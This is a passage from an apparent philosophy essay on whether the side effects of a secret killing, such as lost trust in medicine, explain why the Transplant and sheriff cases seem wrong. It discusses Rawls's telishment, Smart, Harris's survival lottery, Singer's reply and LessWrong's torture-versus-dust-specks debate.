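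*Effectiveness of Organ Donation Information Campaigns in Germany* records 1,046 deceased donors in Germany in 2012, 12.8% fewer than the year before, and 876 in 2013. By 2017 there were 797. Many people blamed the scandal, and *How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors* also attributes the 2012 drop to it.

However, German attitudes hardly changed. Surveys kept finding high support for donation, and the share of people with a donor card rose from 11 or 12% around the turn of the century to 36% in 2018, according to *Attitudes and knowledge about post-mortem organ donation*. This is why *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* rejects the scandal's effect on the public as an explanation for the decline. The main rival explanation is that hospitals were failing to identify possible donors. *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of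 cerebral functions* cites an analysis of 112 million hospital admissions, in which the number of potential donors rose by 13.9% between 2010 and 2015 while actual donations fell by 32.3%.

The scandal may still have caused some of the decline. Donations dropped most sharply when it broke, and a doctor who has just read about colleagues under criminal investigation may be less willing to call the transplant office. We can't tell from these figures whether that happened, but they make it hard to believe that the German public simply got scared and stopped donating.

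### How many lives?

The American figures for 2025 give a rough range for L. Each deceased donor that year provided about 2.5 transplants. If the scandal caused the whole fall of about 440 donors, it prevented roughly 1,100 transplants. If donation would otherwise have grown by another 4%, as it had in 2024, the loss is nearer 2,800. Counting only the observed fall in transplants gives a loss of about 100, all of them kidneys.

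Some patients who miss a transplant survive, because another organ may arrive in time, and dialysis keeps many kidney patients alive while they wait. If, for illustration, one person dies for every four transplants lost, the three estimates become 275, 700 and 25 deaths. With 25 deaths, the surgeon does more harm than good if the chance of exposure is above 16%. The threshold is about 1.5% with 275 deaths and about 0.6% with 700. If twenty people could inform on the surgeon, the chance of exposure is far above all three thresholds.

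The objector's claim is plausible for a real hospital, but it isn't secure, because it assumes the scandal caused the whole change in donation that year. If the scandal caused only a tenth of it, the lowest estimate falls to two or three deaths, and even certain exposure would not cancel the gain. On the other hand, a single year may be too short to measure the harm. The president of the American association of organ recovery groups told ABC News that trust takes years to regain.

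The evidence also comes from cases unlike Transplant. The American reports concerned alleged safety failures in operations that staff called off, on patients whom doctors had believed to be dead or dying. A surgeon who murders a healthy man at his check-up would surely shock people more. But they might see him as a lone criminal and go on trusting other doctors, whereas the 2025 investigations suggested that something was wrong with the system. The figures also measure people's willingness to donate organs after death. None of the studies counted missed check-ups, which is what the readers had in mind when they said that people would be afraid to walk into a clinic.

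### Side effects that favour the killing

Anyone who counts side effects has to count the good ones too. Bentham pointed out that the secondary effects of a harmful act can be beneficial, and can even greatly outweigh the primary harm. His example was punishment, which hurts the offender but discourages people who are tempted to commit the same crime. The same reasoning applies to Foot's judge, who frames an innocent man to satisfy a mob. As long as the public believes the man was guilty, his execution should deter other criminals just as well as a guilty man's would. This side effect is then a further reason to hang him, besides saving the five hostages.

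Paley's landowner raises the same difficulty. His murder would most alarm other landowners who bully their neighbours, and some of them might start behaving better. Paley expected general killing and confusion to follow if people could excuse such an act. He may have been right, but any improvement in the landowners' behaviour should also be counted.

In Transplant, five families avoid losing someone, while a sixth suffers a death. One of the five patients might also be a surgeon who would go on to save hundreds of people. Even the scandal could do some good, since the reports from Kentucky led to a safeguard that may stop staff from preparing to take organs from someone who is still alive.

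Another awkward consequence of the figures about trust is that they seem to favor covering up the killing. Suppose a nurse finds out what the surgeon did. The young man is already dead and the five are recovering. If exposing the surgeon would lead to 275 deaths, the nurse seems to have a strong reason to say nothing, and by the same reasoning a journalist who hears of it should drop the story. One could reply that silence leaves a killer at work, and that a failed cover-up would probably do more damage than the original crime. But those are side effects too, and somebody would have to show that they would lead to more than 275 deaths. Many people would say that the nurse should report the killing without first calculating the side effects.

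### Effects found after the verdict

Side effects are also easy to invent. Someone already certain that the surgeon must not operate can keep thinking of bad consequences until there are enough to support that conclusion, and then stop. There is nearly always another one to find, and hardly anyone can prove that it wouldn't happen.

Paley provides an early example. He realised that if the general consequence of a crime is the example it sets, then a perfectly secret crime seems to lose that part of its guilt. He first answered that this would make secrecy an excuse for anything, and that people would be disappearing all the time. He then added that the Last Judgment will reveal even the most secret actions, so they will eventually become examples. This answer fits his book, which assumes that Christianity is true. But an example that people see only after the world has ended can't tempt anyone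 to commit murder. The answer lets Paley condemn the secret crime, but it doesn't identify the kind of harm that he had said made such acts wrong.

Many modern objectors appeal to trust as readily as earlier ones appealed to the Last Judgment. The German scandal shows that a story about lost trust can be widely accepted even when surveys and donor cards are evidence against it. The best protection is to write down an estimate of the effect before deciding what the surgeon should do, and to use the same estimate for acts one approves of. For instance, someone who thinks a single killing would empty the hospitals should be willing to say how much they would have expected the Kentucky reports to affect the number of transplants in 2025.

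The break-even table also helps check whether an objector is working backwards from his verdict. Suppose he says exposure would lead to about fifty deaths, which is enough to support his verdict if the chance of exposure is one in ten. When he is told the chance is really one in a hundred, he raises his estimate to five hundred, and at one in a thousand he raises it to five thousand. Nothing about the public's reaction has changed between these answers, so he is choosing the numbers to fit the verdict.

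## Judging the single act or the institution behind it

The break-even calculation treats the surgeon's operation as a single event and adds up its consequences. But a surgeon holds a position governed by rules, so anyone judging the case can also ask what rules would entitle a surgeon to kill the young man, and whether people would be better off living under them. The two approaches can lead to opposite verdicts. One secret killing might save four lives on balance, even if patients would soon stop going to a hospital that authorised such killings.

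### Carritt's innocent man

The best-known argument for looking at the institution concerns punishment. In *Ethical and Political Thinking* (1947), the philosopher E. F. Carritt objected that utilitarians would have to approve of hanging innocent people. Suppose a very cruel kind of crime becomes common and the police can't catch any of the criminals. If officials could frame an innocent man so well that everyone believed he was guilty, hanging him might deter the real criminals. Carritt saw only one way in which this would fall short of an ideal utilitarian punishment. Hanging a real criminal would also prevent any crimes he might have gone on to commit, whereas the innocent man was unlikely to commit any.

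Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, answered on the utilitarians' behalf, without claiming that their theory is true. He imagined a boy who asks his father why J was put in jail. The father says that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people are put in jail at all, the father will say something about protecting good people from bad ones. The first answer is about what J did in the past, which is how retributivists justify punishment, since they think wrongdoers deserve it. The second is about the future benefits of having jails, which is how utilitarians justify it. Rawls thought that both were right, but about different jobs. Legislators should consider consequences when they design the penal system, while judges should consider whether the accused broke the law.

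Carritt doesn't say who makes the decision in his story. He wrote about when "we" are justified in inflicting pain, and Rawls asked who "we" are. "We" might be judges, legislators or a group of private citizens. The institution needs rules for who has the authority to pick the victim and when they may use it. Until we know those rules, we can't tell whether the institution would do more good than harm.

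Rawls therefore supplied some rules for an institution he called telishment. Its officials may arrange the trial and condemnation of an innocent man whenever they think this would be best for society, but only during a wave of crimes like the one they charge him with. The officials are judges of the higher courts, who consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature.

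It is hard to see how anyone could enforce these limits. Officials whose job is to deceive the public can't publish their reasons, and an outsider who uncovered a frame-up couldn't easily tell whether the officials had authorised it. People who heard of a conviction also wouldn't know whether to pity the convicted man, or whether the same thing might happen to them. Rawls concluded that a utilitarian justification of telishment is most unlikely.

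Public telishment would also spoil the deterrent effect Carritt had in mind. Hanging the innocent man deters people because they think the police have caught a criminal. Suppose a country hangs ten people a year for murder, and everyone knows that officials have framed about four of them. Anyone planning a murder can work out that the police catch about six murderers a year. The other four hangings make innocent people less safe without making murder any riskier. Rawls compared punishment to a system of prices, which works because people can avoid paying by not buying. Hanging innocent people is more like changing the prices at random every day and telling customers what they owe after they have agreed to buy.

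A government might try to keep the institution secret so that people kept trusting the courts. Rawls rules this out because, on his account, people must know the rules of a practice. Binder and Smith, in *Framed*, find a similar requirement in Bentham. They argue that he was mainly concerned with designing a government that could identify the public good, pursue it and be seen to do so. Officials who deceive the public undermine the public knowledge about consequences that such a government needs, so Bentham's theory excludes framing the innocent. This is a good defence of Bentham, but someone who holds only that consequences determine what is right still has to show that secrecy would always do more harm than good.

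### Why a judge may not reopen the question

One could accept all this about telishment and still think a judge in an ordinary court should convict an innocent man on the rare occasion when it would do enough good. Rawls thought people find this view natural because they misunderstand what kind of rule the judge is following.

Some rules summarise past decisions, an idea Rawls called the summary conception of rules. For example, a dying man asks what is wrong with him, and his visitor decides that not telling him would do more good. After several cases like this, people adopt a rule of not telling. The rule saves time, but anyone may set it aside when a case looks unusual, because it is only a guide to what would do the most good. People could also tell a dying man the truth, or keep it from him, before the rule existed.

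On his other conception, which he called the practice conception, the rules must exist before anyone can perform the acts they describe. Anyone can swing a piece of wood, but nobody can strike out unless the game of baseball exists. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time, people would assume he was joking. He could argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but he would then be speaking as a reformer and not as a batter.

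Punishment is a practice in this sense, since it requires laws, courts and trials. The rules may give a judge some discretion, such as choosing a sentence within certain limits, but they don't let him convict whomever it would be useful to convict. If he thinks judges should have that power, he has to argue for changing the law to establish telishment.

Rawls's argument differs from the one about frightened patients. Someone who objects that killing the young man would damage trust in medicine is adding one more harm to the calculation, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Rawls denies that the judge is entitled to do the calculation.

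Some utilitarians had argued that breaking a promise is nearly always wrong because it damages the practice of promising. W. D. Ross replied that one broken promise may do the practice very little damage. If a son makes a promise to his dying father and nobody else knows about it, breaking it does the practice no damage, yet the son seems just as bound to keep it. Rawls agreed that damage to the practice can't explain the obligation. People make promises so that others can plan ahead without wondering whether the promisor will find something better to do. If promisors could excuse breaking a promise by saying it was best on the whole, there would be little point in asking for one.

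He did allow one exception. He thought utilitarians would want every practice to include the defence that keeping to the rules would have had extremely severe consequences. He distinguished this from a general permission to weigh each case, but it still leaves room for Carritt's objection. If the wave of crime is terrible enough, the judge can claim that acquitting the man would have extremely severe consequences. A law that allowed this defence would amount to telishment with a higher threshold, and the problems of secrecy and unchecked power would return. Proposals for torture warrants raise the same difficulty.

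### The charge of rule worship

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian, thought it irrational to follow a rule when doing so causes harm. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagined a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. It would be sensible to follow the rule if you were in a hurry or suspected yourself of bias. But he called it "superstitious rule-worship" to follow the rule when you have worked out the consequences, trust your calculation, and know that breaking it in this case would prevent misery.

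He compared such people to sailors whose almanac gives a ship's position correctly 99% of the time, while a long calculation from the original observations is always right. Sailors who lacked time for the calculation would do well to use the almanac. But they would be fools to steer by the almanac after doing the calculation and finding that the two disagreed.

Smart later wrote that this article contained bad errors and recommended a revised version, but he made the same charge in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). Rule utilitarians say it is better for everybody to keep a good rule than for nobody to. Smart answered that these aren't the only possibilities, since some people can keep the rule while others break it. He also described David Lyons's argument that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. If breaking a rule in certain circumstances would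 have the best consequences, a better rule would contain an exception for those circumstances. If we keep adding exceptions, we get a rule that requires exactly what act utilitarianism requires. Smart went further and suggested that this rule would simply be "maximize probable benefit".

Lyons's argument works against rules that nobody has to teach, remember or enforce, but it is less convincing against the rules of a real institution. Actual judges make mistakes, so a rule that would be best for infallible judges may be terrible for them. A law telling judges to convict the innocent whenever this maximizes benefit would have the same content as act utilitarianism, but it would also create officials with this power and make people fear them, which is why telishment is so unattractive.

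Smart's almanac is also a poor model for a practice. It records facts about the sky that would be the same if nobody had printed it, so it resembles the rule about dying patients more than the rules of a court. But his objection doesn't depend on the almanac. A set of teaching notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 16*, raises the same difficulty about baseball. A batter can't have a fourth strike, but someone can throw a child the ball again and ask whether doing so is justified. Similarly, if punishment means a penalty for breaking the law, a judge can't "punish" a man he knows to be innocent, but he can still have him hanged. Rawls has shown that the judge couldn't defend this by appealing to his role, but not that it makes no sense to ask whether the judge should do it.

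This becomes more pressing if the official can break the rule in secret. Suppose a country has considered telishment and rejected it for the reasons Rawls gave. A judge there frames one man, nobody finds out, and the courts carry on as before. The institution is the best one available, and his act hasn't harmed it.

Smart discussed two secret breaches of this kind. In the first, you promise a friend who is dying on a desert island that his fortune will go to a jockey club. After your rescue you give it to a hospital, which can do more good with it, and nobody else knows about the promise. In the second, the authorities have banned watering gardens during a drought, and you secretly water a hidden corner where you grow flowers for a home for old ladies. Smart thought it would be right to give the money to the hospital. He was less sure about the flowers, because knowing you had broken the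 rule would make it hard for you to urge others to keep it. He also thought anyone who discovered the broken promise would be right to condemn you, because condemning people who break promises does good even when breaking the promise did good too.

Rawls replied to the case of the secret promise in a footnote. If the son considers, as a reformer rather than a promisor, whether the practice should let people break promises that nobody else knows about, he will see that it shouldn't, because then nobody could ask for or give a binding promise in private, and people often want to. A rule permitting such breaches can't be secret even if the breaches are, and neither can a rule that lets surgeons kill when they are sure they won't get caught.

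This explains why no sensible institution would let anyone break its rules in secret, but not why someone who secretly breaks them anyway, and does more good than harm, has acted wrongly. Act utilitarians can therefore accept the rules Rawls recommends and still approve of breaking them in such a case.

### Could an unjust institution be useful?

Rawls thought that assessing institutions makes utilitarianism much less likely to justify cruelty, but he left open that it might still justify some cruel institution. H. J. McCloskey, known for the case of a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot, pressed this point. According to Smart and Williams, he argued that an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one, so utilitarians can't escape the problem by talking about rules instead of acts. *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* (McCloskey, 1965) holds that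 we have to know which punishments are just before we can say which are permissible, and that whether a punishment is just doesn't depend on how much happiness it produces.

Telishment is too easy a test, because it relies on deception and would probably fail for that reason. An institution that openly accepted more wrongful convictions in exchange for less crime would be harder to dismiss. In *Three Problems with Contractarian-Consequentialist Ways of Assessing Social Institutions*, Pogge (1995) asks what would follow if we chose a penal system only by how well people could expect to do under it. People might accept lower standards of evidence and more frequent executions, since a small risk of being executed by mistake could be worth taking if it reduced the risk of dying early in other ways.

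One of Pogge's examples is drunk driving. The lowest estimate he cites is that the United States would avoid 10,000 early deaths a year if nobody drove drunk. Over seventy years, this gives each resident about one chance in four hundred of dying because of a drunk driver. Suppose, for illustration, that executing 500 drivers a year, fifty of them innocent, would halve the 10,000 deaths. Everyone would then be safer on average, and nobody would have to deceive the public. Pogge mentions one side effect, which is that a drunk driver stopped by the police might kill the officer because he has little left to lose. But side effects would have to cause 4,500 extra deaths a year to cancel the gain. Pogge still expects us to resist such reforms strongly.

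Most people already tolerate some wrongful convictions, because any court that convicts the guilty will occasionally convict an innocent person. Perhaps it matters whether officials know that the person is innocent, which is where Paley drew the line. He wanted courts to convict more of the guilty, so he rejected the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But *Utilitarianism and the Punishment of the Innocent* (1997), a historical article which argues that utilitarians never had to approve of framing people, quotes his denial that even the humblest person's life should ever be "knowingly sacrificed". Paley's distinction fits how many people feel, but it is harder to derive from utility, since the innocent man dies and his family loses him whether the court convicted him knowingly or by mistake.

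Rawls later accepted part of what Pogge describes. *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* quotes a passage from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* about strict liability, under which courts can convict people who were not at fault. Rawls thought citizens might accept such a law as the lesser of two evils if their liberty would be at greater risk without it.

### The survival lottery

Deception and abuse of power account for much of what is wrong with telishment. Imagining an institution that kills innocent people for the general good, but does so openly and by fair rules, can help us find out whether anything else is wrong with such killing. The philosopher John Harris designed one in 1975. *The Survival Lottery* begins with two dying patients, Y and Z, who need a heart and lungs respectively. Surgeons have perfected transplants but have no spare organs. Y and Z point out that killing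 one healthy person, A, would save them both. When the doctors answer that they mustn't kill the innocent, Y and Z reply that they are innocent too, and that leaving them to die just favours people lucky enough to stay healthy.

They agree that doctors shouldn't grab passers-by off the street, partly because of the terror this would cause. They propose instead that everyone receive a lottery number. Whenever at least two patients could be saved by transplants and no organs are available from natural deaths, the doctors ask a central computer for a donor. It picks a suitable person at random, and the doctors kill that person and distribute the organs.

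The scheme has several safeguards. Doctors don't choose the victim, so they can't use the lottery against people they dislike. Patients who brought their illness on themselves, such as heavy smokers with lung cancer, can't benefit. If most recipients are old, programmers can adjust the draw to keep a reasonable balance of ages in the population.

Suppose that in a country of ten million people, 1,000 die each year because they can't get an organ. If each donor saves two people, the lottery kills 500 and saves all 1,000. Each person's annual risk of dying for lack of an organ or being killed to supply one falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, or to 1 in 40,000 if each donor saves four.

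Harris accepts that people might lie awake fearing they will be chosen, but he suggests that the chance of this could be smaller than the chance of dying on the roads, which doesn't keep most of us awake. Fetching unwilling donors would be horrible for everyone involved, but Y and Z answer that deaths from organ failure are horrible too, and that the lottery would mean fewer of them. This reply assumes that people's distress depends mainly on the number of deaths, which is doubtful. The French donors signed the register of refusals after reading about Kentucky, even though they were in hardly any more danger than before.

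Like some of Econlib's readers, Harris considers using only the dying as donors, for instance by giving Y's lungs to Z. Y and Z object that this treats the sick as a class whose lives matter less. Replying that they are about to die anyway doesn't work, because they wouldn't be about to die under the lottery.

He admits that an unscrupulous programmer could misuse the lottery, and that it would often be agonisingly difficult to decide whether patients had caused their own illness. But he insists that rejecting the scheme also does harm, because Y, Z and many others like them would die.

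### Singer's reply about incentives

Peter Singer shared much of Harris's view of killing and letting die, but thought the lottery would fail on utilitarian grounds. In *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977), he first made the scheme more attractive. People would apply to join it, as they might a mutual benefit society, and only members could receive organs or be called on to give them. If members understood what they were agreeing to, it would be hard to say the draw violated their rights.

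But membership would change how people behave. At present, someone who loves rich food has to worry about his heart. If he joins the lottery, he can eat what he likes and get a new heart from a healthier member when his own fails. Overeating wouldn't make the computer more likely to choose him, and may even protect him. Worn-out organs are useless for transplants, so the organisers would probably leave him out of the draw and take organs from members who exercise and eat sensibly.

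Harris had hoped to prevent this by excluding people who cause their own illnesses. Singer replied that almost everybody contributes to their own illnesses in some way. Smoking and drinking affect several organs, and there was evidence against sugar, meat and more than two eggs a week. The organisers would also have to consider whether patients wore seat belts, played dangerous sports or worked as coal miners. If they let careless members benefit while careful ones lost out, people's health would get steadily worse. Otherwise they would have to regulate nearly everything members did, and Singer pictured the Mafia growing rich on illegal cake shops.

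Insurers deal with a milder form of this problem by charging careless drivers more, and welfare schemes do so by keeping benefits low. People put up with some waste in both cases because it costs them only money, but they would feel differently about waste that made someone more likely to kill them.

Singer's argument shows why we need to look at the whole institution. Nobody takes up smoking because one surgeon once killed one patient, so a calculation about that act wouldn't include any effect on how people look after their health. That effect appears only when people can rely on the lottery to replace their organs.

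Singer doesn't estimate the size of this effect, which would have to be large. In the imaginary country, the lottery kills one person for every two it saves. To do worse than having no lottery, it would have to kill more than 1,000 people a year, so the number who need organs would have to rise above 2,000, or above 4,000 if each donor saves four. People would still have other reasons to look after themselves, since illness is unpleasant even when a transplant is available. But careless living also causes deaths that no transplant can prevent, and it would reduce the supply of healthy donors. Singer may be right that the scheme would eventually cost more lives than it saved, but the weaker incentive to stay healthy isn't enough to prove it.

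Singer's objection is also a strange reason for rejecting the lottery if it is the only one. A drug that stopped people from damaging their organs would remove it, and the lottery would then be a good idea. Singer was willing to accept something like this. He described his conclusion as an extension of Harris's position, not a refutation, because both thought ordinary views about killing and letting die are mistaken.

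### Sending the police instead

Another version of the case moves the killing outside the hospital. Parliament passes a law that allows the police to kill anyone whose organs would save at least five patients, and the police find suitable people by searching genetic databases. Surgeons never harm anyone who comes to them, so nobody has a new reason to avoid a check-up. Most people would probably find this law at least as disturbing as the surgeon's secret operation. If so, fear of hospitals can't fully explain why these cases disturb them.

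Someone who explains the verdict by side effects can point to different ones. The law would let a government kill anyone it disliked, as long as it could find five matching patients. People would refuse genetic tests, stay off official records and avoid police stations even when they had a crime to report. Some would carry weapons or bribe officers to choose someone else. Others would damage their own organs because they would rather live with a serious illness than be killed for a healthy liver.

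These harms follow from the powers the law gives the police, so anyone could predict them before deciding whether to support the law. They are good reasons to vote against it. But these harms fall mostly on people the police don't kill, and the person the police kill seems to have a separate complaint.

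## When the case stipulates that there are no side effects

An author can test whether the victim has a complaint of his own by stipulating that nobody else has one. Nobody will ever learn of the killing, so nobody's trust suffers, nobody copies it and no institution changes. The author then asks again whether the killing is wrong. Some readers think this is the only way to get a clear answer, while others think the author has discarded the evidence.

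### The sheriff nobody will catch

McCloskey's small-town sheriff can prevent serious riots only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In J. J. C. Smart's retelling in Smart and Williams, the riots would kill hundreds of people. Utilitarians can usually answer that somebody might discover what the sheriff did, and that people would then lose their respect for the law, with results far worse than even hundreds of painful deaths.

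McCloskey gave the sheriff excellent evidence that nobody would discover the frame-up. A critic might still object that the sheriff is sure the innocent man will die, because he is arranging it, but can only think it likely that the riots will happen otherwise. McCloskey could answer this by stipulating that the riots are just as certain. Smart admitted that someone like McCloskey could keep strengthening the story until a utilitarian had to agree that the sheriff must frame the man.

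Even if we judge institutions instead of acts, an author can still stipulate away the side effects by imagining telishment with scrupulous officials and a public that never suspects them. Byas makes a related objection in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob* to theories that tell legislators to consider consequences and judges to consider desert. He argues that these theories avoid the usual objection about punishing the innocent but not the point behind it, because someone can construct new cases with the same problems.

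Thomson was comparing the surgeon in Transplant with a bystander at a switch, so she didn't need to stipulate secrecy. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong did, because he was presenting an objection to utilitarianism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The economist John Quiggin quoted his version in a blog post, *Counterintuitive intuitions* (John Q, 2006). In Sinnott-Armstrong's version, the source of the organs stays secret, nobody catches or punishes the doctor, and the doctor knows all this with high probability, even though many other people help with the operation. That is a lot to stipulate, since we found a 64% chance of exposure with only twenty possible informers.

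The line about nobody suspecting the doctor is harder to trace. Practical Ethics credits it to Foot, and *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, credits it to Thomson, but neither wrote it.

### What the stipulation tests

If you imagine the killing staying secret and still think it wrong, the loss of trust wasn't your whole reason for condemning it. It may still have been part of your reason, or even enough by itself. Similarly, if a fallen tree and a flood both block a road, removing the tree won't clear the road, even though the tree alone would have stopped traffic. The test also doesn't identify your other reason, which might be the young man's right to his own body, or the trust he placed in this particular doctor when he came for a check-up.

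All of this assumes that people can set the side effects aside when an author tells them to, which is a question for psychologists.

LessWrong's readers call the general technique the *least convenient possible world*. The site's wiki entry of that name recommends that anyone arguing against an idea imagine that every detail goes against his objection. This is meant to keep people honest about their reasons. Suppose someone says the surgeon shouldn't operate because bodies reject strangers' organs. We tell him to assume the tissue matches. If he then says people would be frightened, we tell him to assume they never find out. Someone who produces a new objection each time probably has a reason he hasn't mentioned or hasn't noticed.

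A gentler way to find the reason is to accept his first answer and ask what would have to change for him to approve of the killing. He might say that the young man would have to agree to it. We would then know what he cares about without having to remove his objections one at a time.

The technique has limits. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, pointed out that no way of making decisions does well in every imaginable world, because we can always imagine an all-powerful being that punishes people for using it. So a principle isn't faulty merely because it does badly in a world built to defeat it. But this doesn't help the utilitarian much with the sheriff, because nobody in that story punishes utilitarians. The sheriff follows their principle, it works exactly as they hoped, and many people find what he does appalling.

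### Torture and dust specks

LessWrong's readers have also argued about whether an author may remove side effects at all. They were discussing a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, in which you must choose between torturing one person for fifty years and letting each of 3^^^3 people get a speck of dust in the eye.

The arrows are a way of writing very large numbers:

- 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.
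- 3^^3 is a tower of three 3s, which means 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is also a tower of 3s, but with 7,625,597,484,987 of them.

Even a tower of four 3s equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81 digits.

If harms add up, a dust speck in enough people's eyes is worse than fifty years of torture. In *A response to "Torture vs. Dustspeck"*, a LessWrong user accepted for the sake of argument that harms add up, but still refused the torture. The poster argued that such a choice has consequences beyond the suffering it inflicts, because it also helps decide what kind of society people live in, and that no acceptable society would pick out one person for the worst possible suffering to spare others a trivial one. Similarly, we let the state tax everybody, but we wouldn't let it enslave a fifth of the population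 to pay for its needs.

A reader called prase replied that the poster had changed the puzzle, which compares torture with specks, by adding a society that tolerates torture to the torture side. We could just as well assume that only the person choosing ever knows about the victim, and then society stays as it was.

The poster answered with a formula, u(n) = s(n) + Z(n), where n is one of the options, s(n) is the suffering it directly causes, Z(n) is the harm done by all its secondary consequences, and u(n) is the total harm. Utilitarians hold that every consequence counts, so they should compare the totals. The puzzle doesn't mention secrecy, so setting Z to zero adds a special condition. That condition favours choosing the torture, because the poster knew of no secondary harm from the specks.

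Small numbers make it easier to see what they disagree about. Suppose a speck does 1 unit of harm, fifty years of torture does 100, and only 120 people would get specks.

| Option | Direct harm, s | Secondary harm, Z | Total harm, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture one person | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Specks for 120 people | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The torture does less direct harm, but its total is higher once we include 50 units for the damage to society. Prase and the poster could both accept every number in this table. Prase is asking whether many tiny harms can outweigh one terrible harm, and we can answer that from the first column of figures. The poster is asking which option a utilitarian should choose in a world where torture has its usual effects, and for that we need the last column.

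I think prase is right about what the puzzle was for. Someone who rejects the torture only because of Z has in effect agreed that it would be the better choice without Z, which is the conclusion most people find hard to accept. But the poster is right that removing Z is a condition. "All else equal" requires only that the secondary effects be the same for both options, and an author who wants there to be none should say so. Yudkowsky did so only for the specks. He later recalled specifying that they had no distant consequences, such as car crashes, but he allowed the torture any lasting consequences no larger than a moderately sized galaxy.

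### How large the side effects would have to be

He could be relaxed because the number of specks is so big. In the table, Z changes the result because it is 50 and the direct harms differ by only 20. If 1,000 people got specks, the direct harms would differ by 900, and Z would have to exceed that to change the result. With a million people, it would have to exceed 999,900. The side effects of the torture would have to grow with the number of specks, and there is no reason why the damage to one society should do that.

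Suppose choosing the torture corrupted our society so badly that it went on to torture ten billion people for fifty years each, or about 1.6 billion seconds per person. If every second were as bad as a billion billion specks, the side effects would equal about 1.6 × 10³⁷ specks. If there were another planet ruined like this for every atom in the observable universe, the total would rise to roughly 10¹¹⁷ specks, and subtracting that from 3^^^3 would make no noticeable difference. So if every speck counts for the same small amount, nothing that happens to one society can make the torture the worse choice.

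The exception is a side effect of the torture that reaches as many people as the specks do. If all 3^^^3 people learned of the torture and each spent an evening worrying about being next, the worry alone would outweigh the specks, because an evening's worry is worse than a speck in the eye. Scale helped the objector in the same way in the surgeon's case, where one operation could frighten millions of people. Ruling out this side effect requires the stipulation that nobody knows about the torture.

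### An argument that doesn't mention side effects

Prase also argued for choosing the torture without using a formula for harm or making any assumption about its consequences. Torturing one person for fifty years is better than torturing ten people for fifty years minus one second each. To disagree, you would have to be willing to torture nine more people for almost fifty years to spare one person a single second. By the same reasoning, torturing those ten is better than torturing a hundred people for another second less, and so on.

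In the full version, each step multiplies the number of victims by ten and makes the pain very slightly shorter and milder. After about 38 billion steps, the number of victims is 1 followed by 38 billion zeros, and a hot needle with a microscopic tip touches each victim's skin for only a hundredth of a second. A speck of dust in the eye is worse than that, and 3^^^3 is far more people. If every step made things worse, the specks must be worse than the original torture. Anyone who still prefers the specks has to find a step at which multiplying the victims by ten, while reducing each one's pain by about a billionth, makes things better.

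The poster's point about society doesn't help with the early steps, since a society that tortures ten people is hardly better than one that tortures one. It could help only at a step where the pain stops being torture. Another reader proposed drawing such a line, so that any torture is worse than any number of lesser pains. Prase asked how bad it would be to cross that line. If it is finitely bad, you might have to give a billion people an electric shock lasting 7.4999 seconds to save one person from a shock of 7.5001 seconds, although nobody could feel the difference. If it is infinitely bad, the slightest chance of torture outweighs everything else, and before buying a banana you would have to ask whether it made torture more likely.

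These are serious difficulties, but many people would rather accept them than approve of the torture. They reject adding up small harms across different people. This is a real disagreement with the utilitarian, and it becomes clear only after everyone stops discussing what the torture would do to society.

### Accepting the verdict

A utilitarian who agrees to leave out the side effects can accept the conclusion. Smart did so reluctantly. McCloskey had written that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew of who was "happy" to say that the sheriff should frame the man. Smart objected that he wasn't happy about it even in his most utilitarian moods. He hoped that such a situation would never be more than a logical possibility. He pointed out that utilitarians can consistently hope this, because injustice always causes misery and they would rather not have to choose it as the lesser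 evil.

Smart's main reason was that refusing is also hard to accept. If the sheriff does nothing, hundreds of people die painfully. Some philosophers try to balance justice against the amount of suffering, but Smart doubted that anyone could weigh a grave injustice against hundreds of deaths. He thought we just feel pulled one way and then the other.

Smart was also unsure how much the verdict on the sheriff should count against a general principle. Our horror at the framing may come from how our parents raised us, and if so, it might be better to use the principle to correct that feeling. A theory can't improve ordinary morality if it always agrees with it. But he saw that approval of utilitarianism might also come from upbringing. He leaned towards testing particular feelings by general principles, though he admitted that McCloskey's example gave him some sympathy for doing the opposite.

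This position is consistent, and no further detail about the sheriff can refute it. But anyone who holds it must accept that the innocent man's death counts only as one death weighed against hundreds, with no additional moral weight given to the fact that an officer of the law killed him knowing he was innocent.

### Acts that are right only in secret

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that an act might conceivably be right if done in comparative secrecy, even though it would be wrong to do openly. This is consistent, because if consequences decide what is right and publicity changes the consequences, then publicity can change what is right. The surgeon's operation saves a net four lives if it stays secret, but may lead to dozens of deaths if it becomes widely known.

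Sidgwick then applied the same reasoning to his own view. If people generally believed that secrecy could make a killing right, they would trust one another less, and some would use the belief as an excuse. So the belief that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay comparatively secret. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended him in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). On their view, doing something and publicly recommending it are two different acts with different consequences, so one can be right when the other is wrong. (They made the case in a philosophy journal, which may be secret enough.)

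The usual objection is that moral principles must be public. We use them to teach children, to settle disputes and to justify ourselves to the people our actions affect, and a principle that nobody may announce can't do any of this. Bernard Williams mocked the idea of secret principles as "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors, because it suggests an elite that knows the true theory while everybody else follows simple rules. The objection is especially strong for the surgeon, because he can't explain himself to the young man and has to hope that other people go on believing that what he did was monstrous.

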